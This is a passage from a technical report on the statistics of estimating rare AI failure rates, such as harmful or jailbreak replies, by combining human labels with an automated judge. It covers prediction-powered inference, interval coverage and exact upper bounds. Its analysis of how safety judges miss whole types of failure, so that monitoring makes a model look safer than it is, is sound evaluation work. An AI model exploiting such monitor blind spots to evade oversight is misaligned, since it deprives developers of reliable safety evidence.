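| Human labels alone | 1.00 | 0.100% | 1.00 | 0.100% |
| Judge at full weight | 0.50 | 0.100% | 1.50 | 0.100% |
| Tuned on the same labels | 2.50 | 0.050% | 0.94 | 0.083% |
| Tuned on the same labels, clipped | 0.68 | 0.082% | 0.90 | 0.085% |
| Cross-fitted | 2.50 | 0.100% | 1.28 | 0.100% |
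| Cross-fitted, clipped | 0.90 | 0.100% | 1.11 | 0.100% |

The break-even rule thus applies to cross-fitting without clipping. Clipping helps the judge with no false alarms because its best weight is at the edge of the allowed range, and it helps less once false alarms lower the best weight to a third. Tuning on the same labels with clipping has a lower error than the human labels alone in both cases, but its average estimate is 15% to 18% too low. Underestimating the failure rate is the wrong kind of bias for a developer who wants to show that failures are rare. Intervals that ignore the uncertainty in the weight are also too narrow.

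### Experiments with few labels

Eyre and Madras tested power tuning where labels are scarce. Their main dataset holds more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several publicly available language models, and human annotators marked whether each answer was a refusal. For each number of labels, they drew a labelled sample and 1,000 judged examples, estimated the refusal rate, and repeated this 350 times. They compared the average absolute error with the error from using the human labels alone.

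Power tuning reduced the error when results were pooled across models. For individual models, it cut the error by roughly 30% in some cases and raised it by up to 20% in others. Eyre and Madras compared one model where tuning worked with one where it failed. The best weights were similar, but the judge's verdicts had twice the variance in the case that worked. They suspect that low variance causes the failures, because the weight is calculated by dividing the estimated covariance by the variance of the verdicts, and a small divisor magnifies any error in the covariance. Across their other datasets, from fields such as astronomy and ecology, lower variance also went with worse results for power tuning, though there were too few datasets for statistical significance. When failures are rare, a precise judge's verdicts have extremely low variance because it almost never flags anything.

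The paper proposes two remedies, both borrowed from regression. Ridge-PPI adds a penalty α to the divisor, which shrinks the weight towards zero, and chooses α by cross-validation on the labels. Sigmoid-PPI replaces the straight-line adjustment with an S-shaped curve. For the model on which ordinary tuning did 20% worse than the human labels, both remedies did about 10% better.

The four terms of the variance show how much a penalty could help when failures are rare. Dividing by Var(F) + α instead of Var(F) multiplies the weight by a constant. In the standard example, the best constant for cross-fitted tuning is one fifth, which means α is four times the variance of the verdicts. The variance is then 10% below the human-only figure, compared with 50% below when the weight is known. Even that reduction requires the right α, and there are only about two failures to use in choosing it by cross-validation.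 An S-shaped curve adds little when the judge only flags or passes, because the curve then takes just two values and amounts to another choice of weight, one that can never exceed 1.

Eyre and Madras found the largest relative gains at around 20 labels. That many labels can work when the behaviour is common enough to appear in a sample of 20, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, 98% of such samples contain no failures.

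### Rules of thumb from common outcomes

Arawjo's recommended thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 for the squared correlation come from simulations. These compared hypothesis tests that combined a small human-labeled sample with 1,000 judged items against tests on the human labels alone, and measured how many human labels the human-only test would need to detect a real difference equally often. At a squared correlation of 0.4, adding the judged items was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and 1.36 times as many at the low end. At 0.2, the worst configuration averaged only 1.06 times as many.

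When failures are rare, the squared correlation is close to recall × precision, so a judge with 50% recall needs about 80% precision to reach 0.4. A judge with recall below 40% cannot reach 0.4 at any precision, and one with recall below 20% falls short of even the lower threshold, even if it raises no false alarms. Both Qwen models in Gao's jailbreak study had recall below 20%.

The thresholds work well for ruling out weak judges, but a judge that passes them may not produce a gain. With no false alarms, the judge in the standard example has a squared correlation of 0.5 and a Cohen's κ (a common measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.67. These exceed the squared-correlation threshold of 0.4 and the κ of 0.61 that Arawjo offers as an equivalent target, yet cross-fitting on the example's 2,000 labels gives 2.5 times the variance of the human-only estimate.

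Arawjo's simulations do not cover this situation. The paper's standard binary distribution for testing judges has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about half of the outcomes are positive. The paper simulates pass rates as low as 2%, but only for intervals computed without a judge. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 judged items would contain only one failure on average.

The same paper offers a way to stabilize the weight when there are few labels. It clips the estimated weight, recomputes it on 800 random resamples of the labels, and records the share of resamples in which the weight is at least 0.5. The final weight is a blend of the original estimate and that share, with the original estimate counting for n/(n + 20), where n is the number of labels. The two count equally at 20 labels, but at 2,000 the original estimate counts for 99%, so the safeguard has almost no effect even though the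 labels contain only one caught failure. A version suited to rare failures would have to set the blend by the number of caught failures instead of the number of labels.

### The case for tuning at moderate sample sizes

*No Free Lunch* is optimistic about power tuning with a moderate number of labels, because the required judge quality falls as labels accumulate and may be easy to reach. For normally distributed data, cross-fitting beats the human labels alone once the correlation between label and prediction exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is about 0.03 at n = 2,000 labels. In an example with yes-or-no labels, no method was best across a plausible range of judge quality at 20 labels, but tuning was best across the whole range at 50. In an experiment where predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, cross-fitting began to help at about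 20 labels.

The argument holds when both outcomes are common, but the normal-data rule fails badly when one is rare, because it measures the sample by the number of labels, not the number of failures among them. The judge in the standard example has a correlation of 0.71, so more than eight labels would be enough under that rule, but the exact expression requires nearly 8,000. A judge with the same recall and no false alarms would need about 70 labels if 10% of outputs were failures, and about 216,000 at the rate of 3.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for unsafe assistance with self-harm.

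Analysts can avoid the problem by choosing the weight without using the human-labelled sample. Any fixed weight between zero and twice the best one beats the human labels alone, and a weight 50% above or below the best one still achieves three quarters of the gain. The best weight is close to the judge's precision, which analysts can estimate from the many flags in the judged sample. Suppose one flag in three is real. If people read 30 randomly chosen flags from that sample, their estimate of precision will typically be off by about a quarter of the true value, which reduces the gain by about 7% on average. In the standard example, all 30 flags would be real, and the analyst would use the judge at full weight.

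## Why the normal interval misses the true rate

In the standard example, giving the judge full weight halves the variance of the estimate. The usual normal interval takes its width from the labelled sample, where the correction depends on about one missed failure. More than a third of samples contain no missed failure, and the interval is then narrow and centred on the wrong value.

### Samples without a missed failure

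The judge misses a failure in 0.05% of outputs, so the chance that 2,000 labelled outputs include no missed failure is 0.9995^2000, or 36.8%. In such a sample, the judge and the human labellers agree on every output, so the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero. The formula then includes only the small sampling error in the judge's 200,000 verdicts. The resulting interval runs from 0.04% to 0.06%, the same as without the correction, and excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

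The next table shows the interval for each number of missed failures among the labeled outputs, assuming the judge flags its expected 100 outputs in the judged sample.

| Missed failures among the labels | Probability | Estimate | 95% interval | Contains 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.05% | 0.040% to 0.060% | No |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.10% | 0.002% to 0.198% | Yes |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.15% | 0.011% to 0.289% | Yes |
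| 3 to 5 | 8.0% | 0.20% to 0.30% | lower end 0.030% to 0.081% | Yes |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 0.35% or more | lower end 0.110% or more | No |

Adding up the rows that contain the true rate gives a coverage of 63% for a nominal 95% interval. The normal interval from the human labels alone has a coverage of about 86%. It misses the true rate when people find no failures, which happens in 13.5% of samples, because it then has zero width. It also misses when they find eight or more, which happens in 0.1% of samples, because it then lies entirely above the true rate.

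If the judge raises no false alarms and the judged sample is unlimited, an interval based on a labelled sample with no missed failures has zero width and cannot contain the true rate. Coverage therefore has a ceiling:

coverage ≤ 1 − exp(−nπ(1 − s))

The exponent is the expected number of missed failures among the human labels. That number must be at least 3 for the ceiling on coverage to reach 95%, which takes about 6,000 labels in the standard example. But when the expected number is exactly 3, the actual coverage is only about 80%, because samples with a single missed failure also give an interval that ends just short of the true rate.

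False alarms make this collapse less likely because they also count as disagreements. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs, the labeled set contains about two false alarms on average and has only a 5% chance of containing no disagreements. Coverage rises to about 88%, but the standard error grows from 0.050% to 0.087%. Coverage therefore falls furthest short for judges that raise few false alarms, which also reduce the variance most.

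### Skewness

A normal interval treats the estimate as equally likely to fall above or below the true rate. In the standard example, however, the number of missed failures averages one, so it can fall only one below its average but can rise several above it. This gives its distribution a long right tail. Skewness measures this asymmetry, and is 0 for a normal distribution and about 1/√μ for a rare-event count with average μ. The number of missed failures has a skewness of 1, and halving that would take four times as many labels.

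Skewness is especially harmful here because the number of missed failures in the sample determines both the estimate and its standard error. Both increase with that number, so low estimates come with intervals too short to reach the true rate. A well-calibrated 95% interval would lie wholly below the true rate in 2.5% of samples and wholly above it in another 2.5%. In the standard example these figures are 36.8% and 0.06%, so nearly all the errors make the model look safer than it is.

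### The Wald interval's record

With no false alarms and unlimited judge verdicts, the prediction-powered interval at full weight is the ordinary Wald interval for the rate of missed failures, shifted upward by the judge's flag rate. Known results about the Wald interval at low rates therefore also apply to the prediction-powered interval.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the normal interval's exact coverage for many sample sizes and true rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, which they consider realistic for defects in manufacturing, the coverage of the 95% interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 observations and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because a sample with exactly one defect, which occurs about 15% of the time, gives an interval that just reaches 0.5% at 591 observations but ends just below it at 592. Similar drops follow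 at 954 observations (to 85.2%), 1,279 (87.5%), 1,583 (88.9%) and 1,876 (89.8%).

Missed failures in the standard example are one-tenth as common as those defects, so the same drops in coverage occur at about ten times as many labels. The first drop comes at roughly 5,920 labels, and coverage is still just below 90% at about 18,760.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected number of events is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second, even with very large samples. In the standard example, it would take 10,000 labels to expect five missed failures and 20,000 to expect ten. Analysts also can't check whether they meet either rule, because both depend on the rate being estimated. For any fixed sample size, coverage approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero.

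Brown and colleagues trace the errors to the discreteness of the count, which can take only whole-number values, and the skewness of its distribution. Discreteness usually matters more for two-sided intervals, but skewness can matter more for one-sided limits, which a developer needs here. The same three statisticians used asymptotic expansions to confirm the general pattern in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002). In the abstract, they describe the interval's coverage as "persistently poor".

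In their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) similarly argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four benchmark sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They also note that the interval has zero width whenever a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

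Their average of 92.5% understates the problem for rare failures because it is taken over accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and only about 2% of those lie within one percentage point of either end. The standard example has 2,000 labels, yet its interval covers the true rate only 63% of the time when the judge has full weight, although they consider the normal interval appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. The number of missed failures is a better guide to the interval's reliability than the number of labels.

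An easy fix for human labels alone is to use a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, so its width is never zero. By the same count as above, it would cover the true rate in about 94.7% of samples from the standard example. It misses when people find five or more failures, and it is then too high, which is the safer direction. But the formula is for a simple proportion, so it does not apply without further assumptions to an average of label minus verdict, which can also be negative.

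### Coverage on a dataset with 0.15% positives

Most published coverage experiments use outcomes much more common than one in a thousand. One exception is a fraud-detection dataset in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of combining predictions with a limited number of labels. The test set has 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.15%, are fraudulent. The smallest budget covers labels for 2.5% of the transactions, about 3,560. A random sample of that size would contain between five and six frauds on average.

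Over 1,000 repetitions, the nominal 95% interval from randomly chosen labels alone covered the true rate 92.1% of the time. This is close to the expected coverage, because about 8% of such samples contain two frauds or fewer and give intervals that end below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen labels also covered the true rate 92.1% of the time.

That is far better than 63%, even though the data resemble the standard example in that a random sample of this size would include about one of the 39 frauds, out of 223, that the model initially gave a probability below 1%. If the model had returned only yes or no, missed exactly those 39 frauds and raised no false alarms, coverage could not have exceeded about 63%. The result is probably better because the model returned probabilities. A fraud rated at 60% still leaves an error of 0.4 for the rectifier to measure, so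 the estimated variance seldom falls to near zero. The experiment also updated the model after each new label, which may also have helped. A judge that gives graded scores may therefore produce better intervals than one that only flags or passes, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

Three methods in the same experiment used the model's predictions to choose which transactions to label. Their coverage was 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0%. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is frauds that the model confidently classified as legitimate. These are unlikely to be chosen for labeling, and samples without them understate both the fraud rate and the standard error. On the other seven datasets, all methods had coverage close to 95%. Wu and colleagues left the fraud data out of their efficiency comparisons because they considered a gain in precision to mean little without adequate coverage.

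### Better judges and worse intervals

Raising the judge's recall makes the estimate more accurate, but it also makes missed failures rarer in the labelled sample, so the interval is more likely to collapse. The table below assumes a failure rate of 0.1%, 2,000 labels and no false alarms. The standard errors also assume 200,000 judge verdicts.

| Recall | Chance of no missed failure among the labels | Standard error | Coverage, 200,000 verdicts | Coverage, unlimited verdicts |
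|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0.071% | 86% | 86% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.050% | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 67% | 0.032% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.023% | 72% | 18% |

At 90% recall, 82% of samples contain no missed failure, and the estimate in those samples is about 0.09%, only a tenth below the true rate. With 200,000 verdicts, the interval runs from about 0.077% to 0.103%. It often includes the true rate, but only because the judge's flag rate is uncertain. With two million verdicts, the interval would be about a third as wide, and coverage would drop from 72% to about 18%. Collecting more verdicts can therefore make the interval much less reliable while making the estimate slightly more accurate.

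Whether low coverage matters depends on what the interval is for. If a team is tracking a failure rate over time, an error of a tenth is probably harmless. A developer certifying that a rate is below a limit needs to know how often the procedure would certify a model whose rate is above it. Suppose the limit is 0.2% and the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get a one-sided 95% upper bound. The next table gives the chance that this bound falls below 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.2% or higher, that chance should be at most 5%.

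| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Judge with 50% recall | Judge with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (claim is true) | 41% | 74% | 82% |
| 0.20% (at the limit) | 9% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.22% | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 4% | 8% | below 0.1% |
| 0.30% | 2% | 5% | almost never |

When the true rate is at the limit, the judge with 90% recall certifies the model far more often than the nominal error rate allows, but it almost never does so once the true rate reaches 1.25 times the limit. The judge with 50% recall does better at the limit, but it still certifies one in twenty models whose true rate is 1.5 times the limit, which is the more serious error for a safety claim. When no missed failure turns up, the estimate is about s times the true rate, so the true rate is about 1/s times the estimate, or 1.1 times at 90% recall and twice at 50%.

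A developer cannot tell from the normal interval how many failures the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 0.05% of outputs and agrees with every human label. The true failure rate would be 0.05% if the judge catches every failure, 0.1% if it catches half, and 0.15% if it catches a third. Perfect agreement would occur in 37% of labelled samples if the judge catches half, and in 13.5% if it catches a third. The normal interval is the same in all three cases, so a developer who relies on it is in effect assuming high recall, and needs separate evidence for that.

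### Intervals that tuning always narrows

Power tuning might seem to help, since it can reduce the weight on the judge. For the common version, which estimates the weight on the same labels that it then adjusts, Proposition 4.6 of *No Free Lunch* shows that the interval gets narrower regardless of whether the estimate has improved. The analyst picks the weight that makes the estimated variance as small as possible, then uses that same estimated variance to set the width. Writing V for the sample variance of the human labels and Ĉ for the estimated covariance between label and verdict, the estimated variance becomes

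(1/n) · [V − Ĉ²/Var(F)]

This is smaller than V/n, the figure for the human labels alone, unless Ĉ is exactly zero. Even if the judge is useless, the estimated covariance Ĉ will differ a little from zero by chance, so the interval will be narrower than the one from human labels alone although the tuned estimate is less accurate.

The paper tested the effect by drawing repeated small samples from its AlphaFold data and treating the average of the full dataset as the truth. With 20 labels and the original predictions, the nominal 95% interval covered the truth 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave better coverage. With degraded predictions, the cross-fitted interval widened enough to match the coverage of the human labels alone, while the single-sample interval still fell short. Here too, the single-sample version tended to have lower average error despite its worse coverage.

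In the standard example, tuning the weight on the same labels and clipping it gives about the same coverage as full weight, 63%. The interval again misses the true rate when the sample contains no failure that the judge missed. In 13.5% of samples, people find no failures, so the tuned weight and the estimate are both zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. In another 23%, people find failures and the judge has caught all of them, so the weight is close to 1 and the interval is again about 0.04% to 0.06%. Human labels alone would have given an interval containing the true rate in nearly all of that 23%, which is why coverage drops from 86% with human labels alone to 63% with tuning.

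### Adding two invented disagreements

When a judge matches every human label, prediction-powered inference treats it as perfect, although 100% agreement on, say, 30 items is weak evidence of that. Arawjo warns about this in the paper describing evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The package did not guard against the problem when the paper appeared. Arawjo suggests that until it does, researchers might add two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclose this. The two errors cancel in the rectifier but increase its variance. The idea comes from Agresti and Coull's adjusted Wald interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the observed counts. Brown and colleagues recommend that interval for samples larger than 40.

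In the standard example, the adjustment widens the interval for a sample with no missed failures from 0.04%–0.06% to about −0.09%–0.19%. The wider interval contains the true rate, as do the adjusted intervals for samples with one to six missed failures. Coverage rises from 63% to above 99.9%.

The protection weakens at other failure rates. If the judge raises no false alarms and the judged sample is unlimited, coverage of the two-sided interval can fall to about 93%, and nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie below it. Used as a one-sided 95% limit, the adjusted bound can cover the true rate as little as 90% of the time. When the labeled sample contains no failures that the judge missed, the one-sided limit allows for about 2.3 missed failures, whereas an exact calculation allows for 3.

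The invented items should go into every analysis. Adding them only when agreement is perfect, as a literal reading of the warning might suggest, would leave a larger gap in coverage. It would fix the standard example, but if the labels contained three missed failures on average, coverage would still be about 80%, because the interval would still be too short for samples with one missed failure.

Adjusting the interval also removes much of the precision gained from the judge. With one missed failure among the labels, the adjusted interval is 0.10% ± 0.17%. The ordinary interval from the human labels alone, with two failures found, is 0.10% ± 0.14%. This comparison favors the human labels, because their ordinary interval also contains the true rate less often than it should. The same kind of adjustment, adding two failures and two acceptable outputs, would widen it to about ±0.20%. The judge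 then narrows the interval by about 13%, compared with the 29% predicted by the variance formula at full weight. Exact bounds, which count the possible missed failures directly, maintain their coverage at every failure rate.

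## How far a valid upper bound can fall below the human-only bound

An exact bound avoids the normal interval's collapse by treating caught and missed failures separately. The judge flags few outputs, so people can check all of them and learn almost exactly how many failures it caught. The missed failures are among the roughly 199,900 outputs the judge passed, and only the random human sample gives evidence about how many there are.

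### Checking the flags and sampling the rest

The failure rate is the rate of caught failures, πs, plus the rate of missed failures, π(1 − s). The developer can put a Clopper–Pearson limit on each and add them:

1. The judge grades 200,000 outputs and people check every output that it flags. The number of confirmed failures gives an upper limit on the rate of caught failures, with at most a 0.5% chance that the limit is too low.
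2. People label 2,000 random outputs and count the failures that the judge passed. This count gives an upper limit on the rate of missed failures, with at most a 4.5% chance that the limit is too low.
3. The developer adds the two limits.

The sum can be too low only if at least one of the limits is too low, and the chance of that is at most 0.5% + 4.5% = 5%. This holds at any sample size and for any recall. A spreadsheet can calculate the limits because, as Thulin notes, Clopper–Pearson limits are quantiles of beta distributions. For x failures in n outputs and an error of α, the upper limit is the 1 − α quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x.

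The table gives the results for typical counts when 0.1% of outputs fail.

| Method | Confirmed flags | Failures in the 2,000 labels | Limit on caught failures | Limit on missed failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | none used | 2 | – | – | 0.314% |
| Judge with 50% recall, error split 0.5/4.5 | 100 | 1 missed | 0.0644% | 0.2433% | 0.308% |
| Judge with 50% recall, error split evenly | 100 | 1 missed | 0.0608% | 0.2783% | 0.339% |
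| Judge with 100% recall, error split 0.5/4.5 | 200 | 0 missed | 0.1197% | 0.1549% | 0.275% |

With the 50% judge, the variance formula gives a standard error 29% smaller, but the upper bound falls by only 2%, to about 0.306%, even with the best split of the 5% error. The developer has to choose the split before seeing the counts. An even split makes the bound worse than the one from human labels alone, because there is little evidence about the missed failures and the limit on them needs most of the 5%.

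Most of the human-only bound is an allowance for unseen failures. With 2,000 labels, the 95% limit corresponds to 3.0 failures when people find none, 4.7 when they find one and 6.3 when they find two, so the allowance above the observed count is 3.0, 3.7 and 4.3. When the judge catches one of two failures, the allowance falls from 4.3 to 3.7, which lowers the bound by 0.027 percentage points. Sampling error in the flag count and splitting the 5% error probability raise it again by 0.021 points. Averaged over all samples from the standard example, the bound is 0.303% with the judge and 0.310% without it.

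Even if the judge misses no failures, the upper bound falls only to 0.275%, because the developer has to use the same 2,000 labels to verify that the judge misses none. Finding no misses in those labels is still compatible with a missed-failure rate of 0.15%.

A developer who wants to certify that the failure rate is below some limit may care more about how often the bound falls below that limit than about its typical value. The next table gives this probability when the true rate is 0.1%.

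| Limit to certify | Human labels alone | Judge with 50% recall | Judge with 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 14% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.25% | 41% | 37% | almost never |
| 0.35% | 68% | 74% | almost always |
| 0.40% | 86% | 92% | almost always |

The perfect judge mainly makes the bound vary less between samples. The bound no longer depends on how many failures happen to be among the labels, so nearly every sample gives a bound close to 0.275%. This helps when the limit is 0.35%. When the limit is 0.20%, the developer does better without the judge, because a sample that happens to contain no failures gives a human-only bound of 0.15%.

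At lower failure rates the judge stops helping. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe assistance with self-harm. At that rate, people would usually find no failures in 2,000 labels, and the human-only bound would be 0.150%. A judge with 50% recall would flag about four true failures in 200,000 outputs, and the combined bound would be higher, at 0.161%. The developer can't compute both bounds and report the lower one, because each has its own chance of being too low, so they have to choose the method before labeling.

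False alarms do not loosen this bound, because people remove them, but reading them takes time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, people would check about 300 flagged outputs instead of 100. At 1%, they would check about 2,100, more than the whole random sample.

### When the judged outputs are the whole population

Sometimes the developer only wants to know about the 200,000 outputs that the judge graded, such as all replies in one audit. The share of confirmed flags is then known, and the limit on missed failures can use the full 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this case in an appendix, where only the rectifier needs a confidence set. The bound becomes 0.050% + 0.237% = 0.287% for the standard example and 0.100% + 0.150% = 0.250% for a perfect judge. The bound also approaches these values as the number of judge verdicts grows without limit.

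The labelled outputs in such an audit are a sample without replacement, but the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent draws with one common failure probability. In *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, Mattner and Tasto (2014) showed that the one-sided limits can be invalid when this assumption fails, contrary to claims in several papers. Their counterexamples concern lower limits when exactly one event occurs. By symmetry, upper limits can fail when all outputs but one are failures. At a 95% level, the upper limits for every smaller number of failures stay valid, both for sampling without replacement and for independent outputs that each have their own failure probability. A developer could therefore draw one output from each of 2,000 different kinds of conversation and still use the formula to bound the average failure rate from above, as long as the draws are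 independent.

### Two worlds that the labels cannot tell apart

A cleverer construction might give a tighter bound than adding two limits, but no valid bound can go below a certain floor. We can find this floor by comparing two possible worlds. In world A, the judge misses nothing and the failure rate is π. World B is the same except for an extra type of failure, with rate r, that the judge never flags, so its true failure rate is π + r.

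The proof has five steps.

1. The judge's verdicts follow the same distribution in both worlds, and people confirm flagged outputs at the same rate. However many verdicts the developer collects, they give no evidence about which world is real.
2. Only the labels on unflagged outputs can differ. In world A, every unflagged output is acceptable. In world B, each is a hidden failure with probability r/(1 − q), where q is the judge's flag rate.
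3. Every dataset that can occur in world A is free of misses. Its probability in world B is its probability in world A times (1 − r/(1 − q)) raised to the number of unflagged labelled outputs. When flags are rare, this factor is about exp(−rn).
4. A valid 95% bound must fall below π + r in at most 5% of samples from world B. Since each dataset is at most exp(rn) times as likely in world A, the bound can fall below π + r in at most 5% × exp(rn) of samples from world A.
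5. Set r = 2.3/n. Then exp(rn) is 10, and 5% × 10 = 50%. In world A, where the true rate is π, the bound must be at least π + 2.3/n in half of all samples.

The same inequality limits how often the bound can be close to the true rate. The bound can be within 1/n of the true rate in at most 14% of samples from world A, and within 2/n in at most 37%. The smallest distance the inequality allows in every sample is 3.0/n, and the combined bound is exactly that far from the true rate when the judge has graded the whole population.

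With 2,000 labels, 2.3/n is 0.115 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.1%, any valid bound is at least 0.215% in half of all samples, even with a perfect judge and unlimited verdicts. The human-only bound is 0.314% in a typical sample, so no method can lower the typical bound by more than about a third.

In the standard example, the judge misses half of the failures, and one miss is expected among the labels. The most powerful test for distinguishing this case from one with more expected misses (the Neyman–Pearson test) gives a floor of 0.243% for a valid upper bound in half of all samples, about 2.9/n above the true rate. The combined bound is 0.287% with unlimited judge verdicts.

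The floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the excess of the human-only bound over the true rate shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n. A judge can therefore help a lot once the labels contain many failures. With 100 failures among 100,000 labels, the human-only bound is 0.118%. A perfect judge with unlimited verdicts would lower it to 0.103%, and a judge with 50% recall would lower it to 0.113%. The judge with 50% recall cuts the excess over the true rate by a little over a quarter, close to the 29% that the variance formula predicts.

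Each premise of the proof shuts out some kind of extra information:

| Premise | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The bound must be valid whatever the judge's recall is. | Outside knowledge that recall exceeds some level |
| Hidden failures can get the same verdicts and scores as acceptable outputs. | A judge whose score is known to rise for every kind of failure |
| Only human labels give evidence about unflagged outputs. | User reports, adversarial testing, or a second detector known to catch what the judge misses |
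| People label correctly, and the draws are independent. | Labelling errors and clustered samples, both of which raise the floor |

The last premise favours the developer. If people overlook one hidden failure in five, for example, the floor rises from 2.3/n to about 2.9/n. Using a graded score does not by itself avoid the second premise, because a method that assumes nothing about recall must allow for a type of failure that scores as low as ordinary outputs.

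World B requires a judge that is blind to a whole type of failure, and two of the judges in Gao's jailbreak study were nearly blind to harmful replies that opened with a refusal. A developer may still have good reason to think such blindness unlikely, but a bound that relies on this is assuming something about the judge's recall and is only as reliable as that assumption.

The nearest published result concerns a single sample without a judge. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, derived a minimum width for any valid confidence interval for the mean of observations between 0 and 1. The minimum depends on how far one can raise the mean of the true distribution before the new distribution becomes easy to tell apart from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of the probabilities under the two distributions).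 They write that they found no earlier information-theoretic limits of this kind for confidence intervals.

Missed failures in world A are such a sample, with every observation equal to zero. Raising the average to m means giving probability m to a miss, which makes the divergence −ln(1 − m), or about m. The general formula then gives a minimum width of about 2.65/n at the 95% level. This is slightly loose, because the direct calculation for an all-zero sample gives 3.0/n.

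### Prediction-powered intervals that hold at any sample size

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions of prediction-powered inference whose coverage holds at any sample size. Their basic theorem has the same structure as the combined bound. The analyst builds one confidence set for the rectifier with error δ and another for the judge's average with error α − δ, then adds the two sets. The proof adds the two error probabilities. Since the rectifier is an average, its confidence set can be any valid interval for an average of bounded observations.

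The older intervals of this kind come from concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Shekhar and Ramdas list several, including Hoeffding's, which uses only the range of the observations and in effect assumes the largest possible variance. Bernstein's uses the true variance, which the analyst rarely knows, so the empirical Bernstein interval uses an estimate. The next table applies them to the rectifier in the standard example, when the 2,000 labels contain one missed failure and no false alarms. Label minus verdict ranges from −1 to 1, which doubles the terms that depend on the range.

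| Interval for the rectifier, 95% | Distance from estimate to upper end |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.1 percentage points |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil's version) | 1.17 |
| Bernstein, true variance known | 0.38 |
| Clopper–Pearson limit on missed failures, 2.5% error | 0.23 |

All of these distances are large compared with the 0.1% failure rate. In the empirical Bernstein interval, nearly 90% of the distance comes from a term that shrinks as 1/n and does not depend on the variance.

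Angelopoulos and colleagues chose a betting interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for their default algorithm because it performs well in practice. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each observation in turn that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every candidate against which the gambler's wealth has not reached 20.

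Suppose we test the candidate value δ for the share of outputs in which the judge misses a failure, and the labels contain no miss. In a fair game, a bet on "no miss" can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − δ), and only if the gambler would lose everything when a miss occurs. After n labels the wealth is at most (1 − δ)^(−n), or about exp(nδ). This limit reaches 20, the wealth needed to reject δ at 95% confidence, when δ is about 3.0/n, which is the Clopper–Pearson limit for zero events. No betting strategy can rule out smaller values of δ on such a sample.

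The published algorithm is more cautious because it limits each stake to half of what the gambler could risk without going broke and divides the money between bets on a higher and a lower average. On 2,000 labels where the judge and the labellers always agree, its upper limit for the rectifier is about 7.4/n, or 0.37 percentage points. Adding the judge's flag rate of 0.05% gives an upper bound of 0.42%, before any allowance for sampling error in that rate. If the labels contained one failure, which the judge had also caught, the human labels alone would give an upper bound of 0.24%.

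Later methods reduce this waste. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) proposes a strategy that tracks the probability of an eventual rejection under a normal approximation. It reports the tightest intervals to date in its experiments, with the largest gains for low-variance data. Data on rare failures have low variance. The comparison is empirical, and the paper does not claim that its intervals are always the shortest. Its guarantee also allows some dependence between observations, provided that the expected value of each one stays the same regardless of the earlier observations.

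Two other papers build on e-values, which are nonnegative statistics that average at most 1 when a hypothesis is true, like the gambler's wealth. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) replaces some of the true labels in an e-value with corrected predictions, and forms a 95% interval from every parameter value whose e-value stays below 20. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels with a controlled error rate. In an experiment on the prevalence of phishing attacks, its results were comparable to those of existing prediction-powered methods.

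According to the conformal paper, its e-value has nearly the power of one computed from true labels if the sets are small and seldom wrong. But when 0.1% of outputs are failures, the sets can be wrong on every failure and still have an error rate of only 0.1%.

The floor also applies to these methods if they guarantee coverage without assuming anything about recall, because the proof uses only the bound's validity in both worlds. A better method can bring the 7.4/n closer to the floor, but it can't make the judge's verdicts informative about failures that don't affect those verdicts.

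### Six missed cases among 361 unflagged posts

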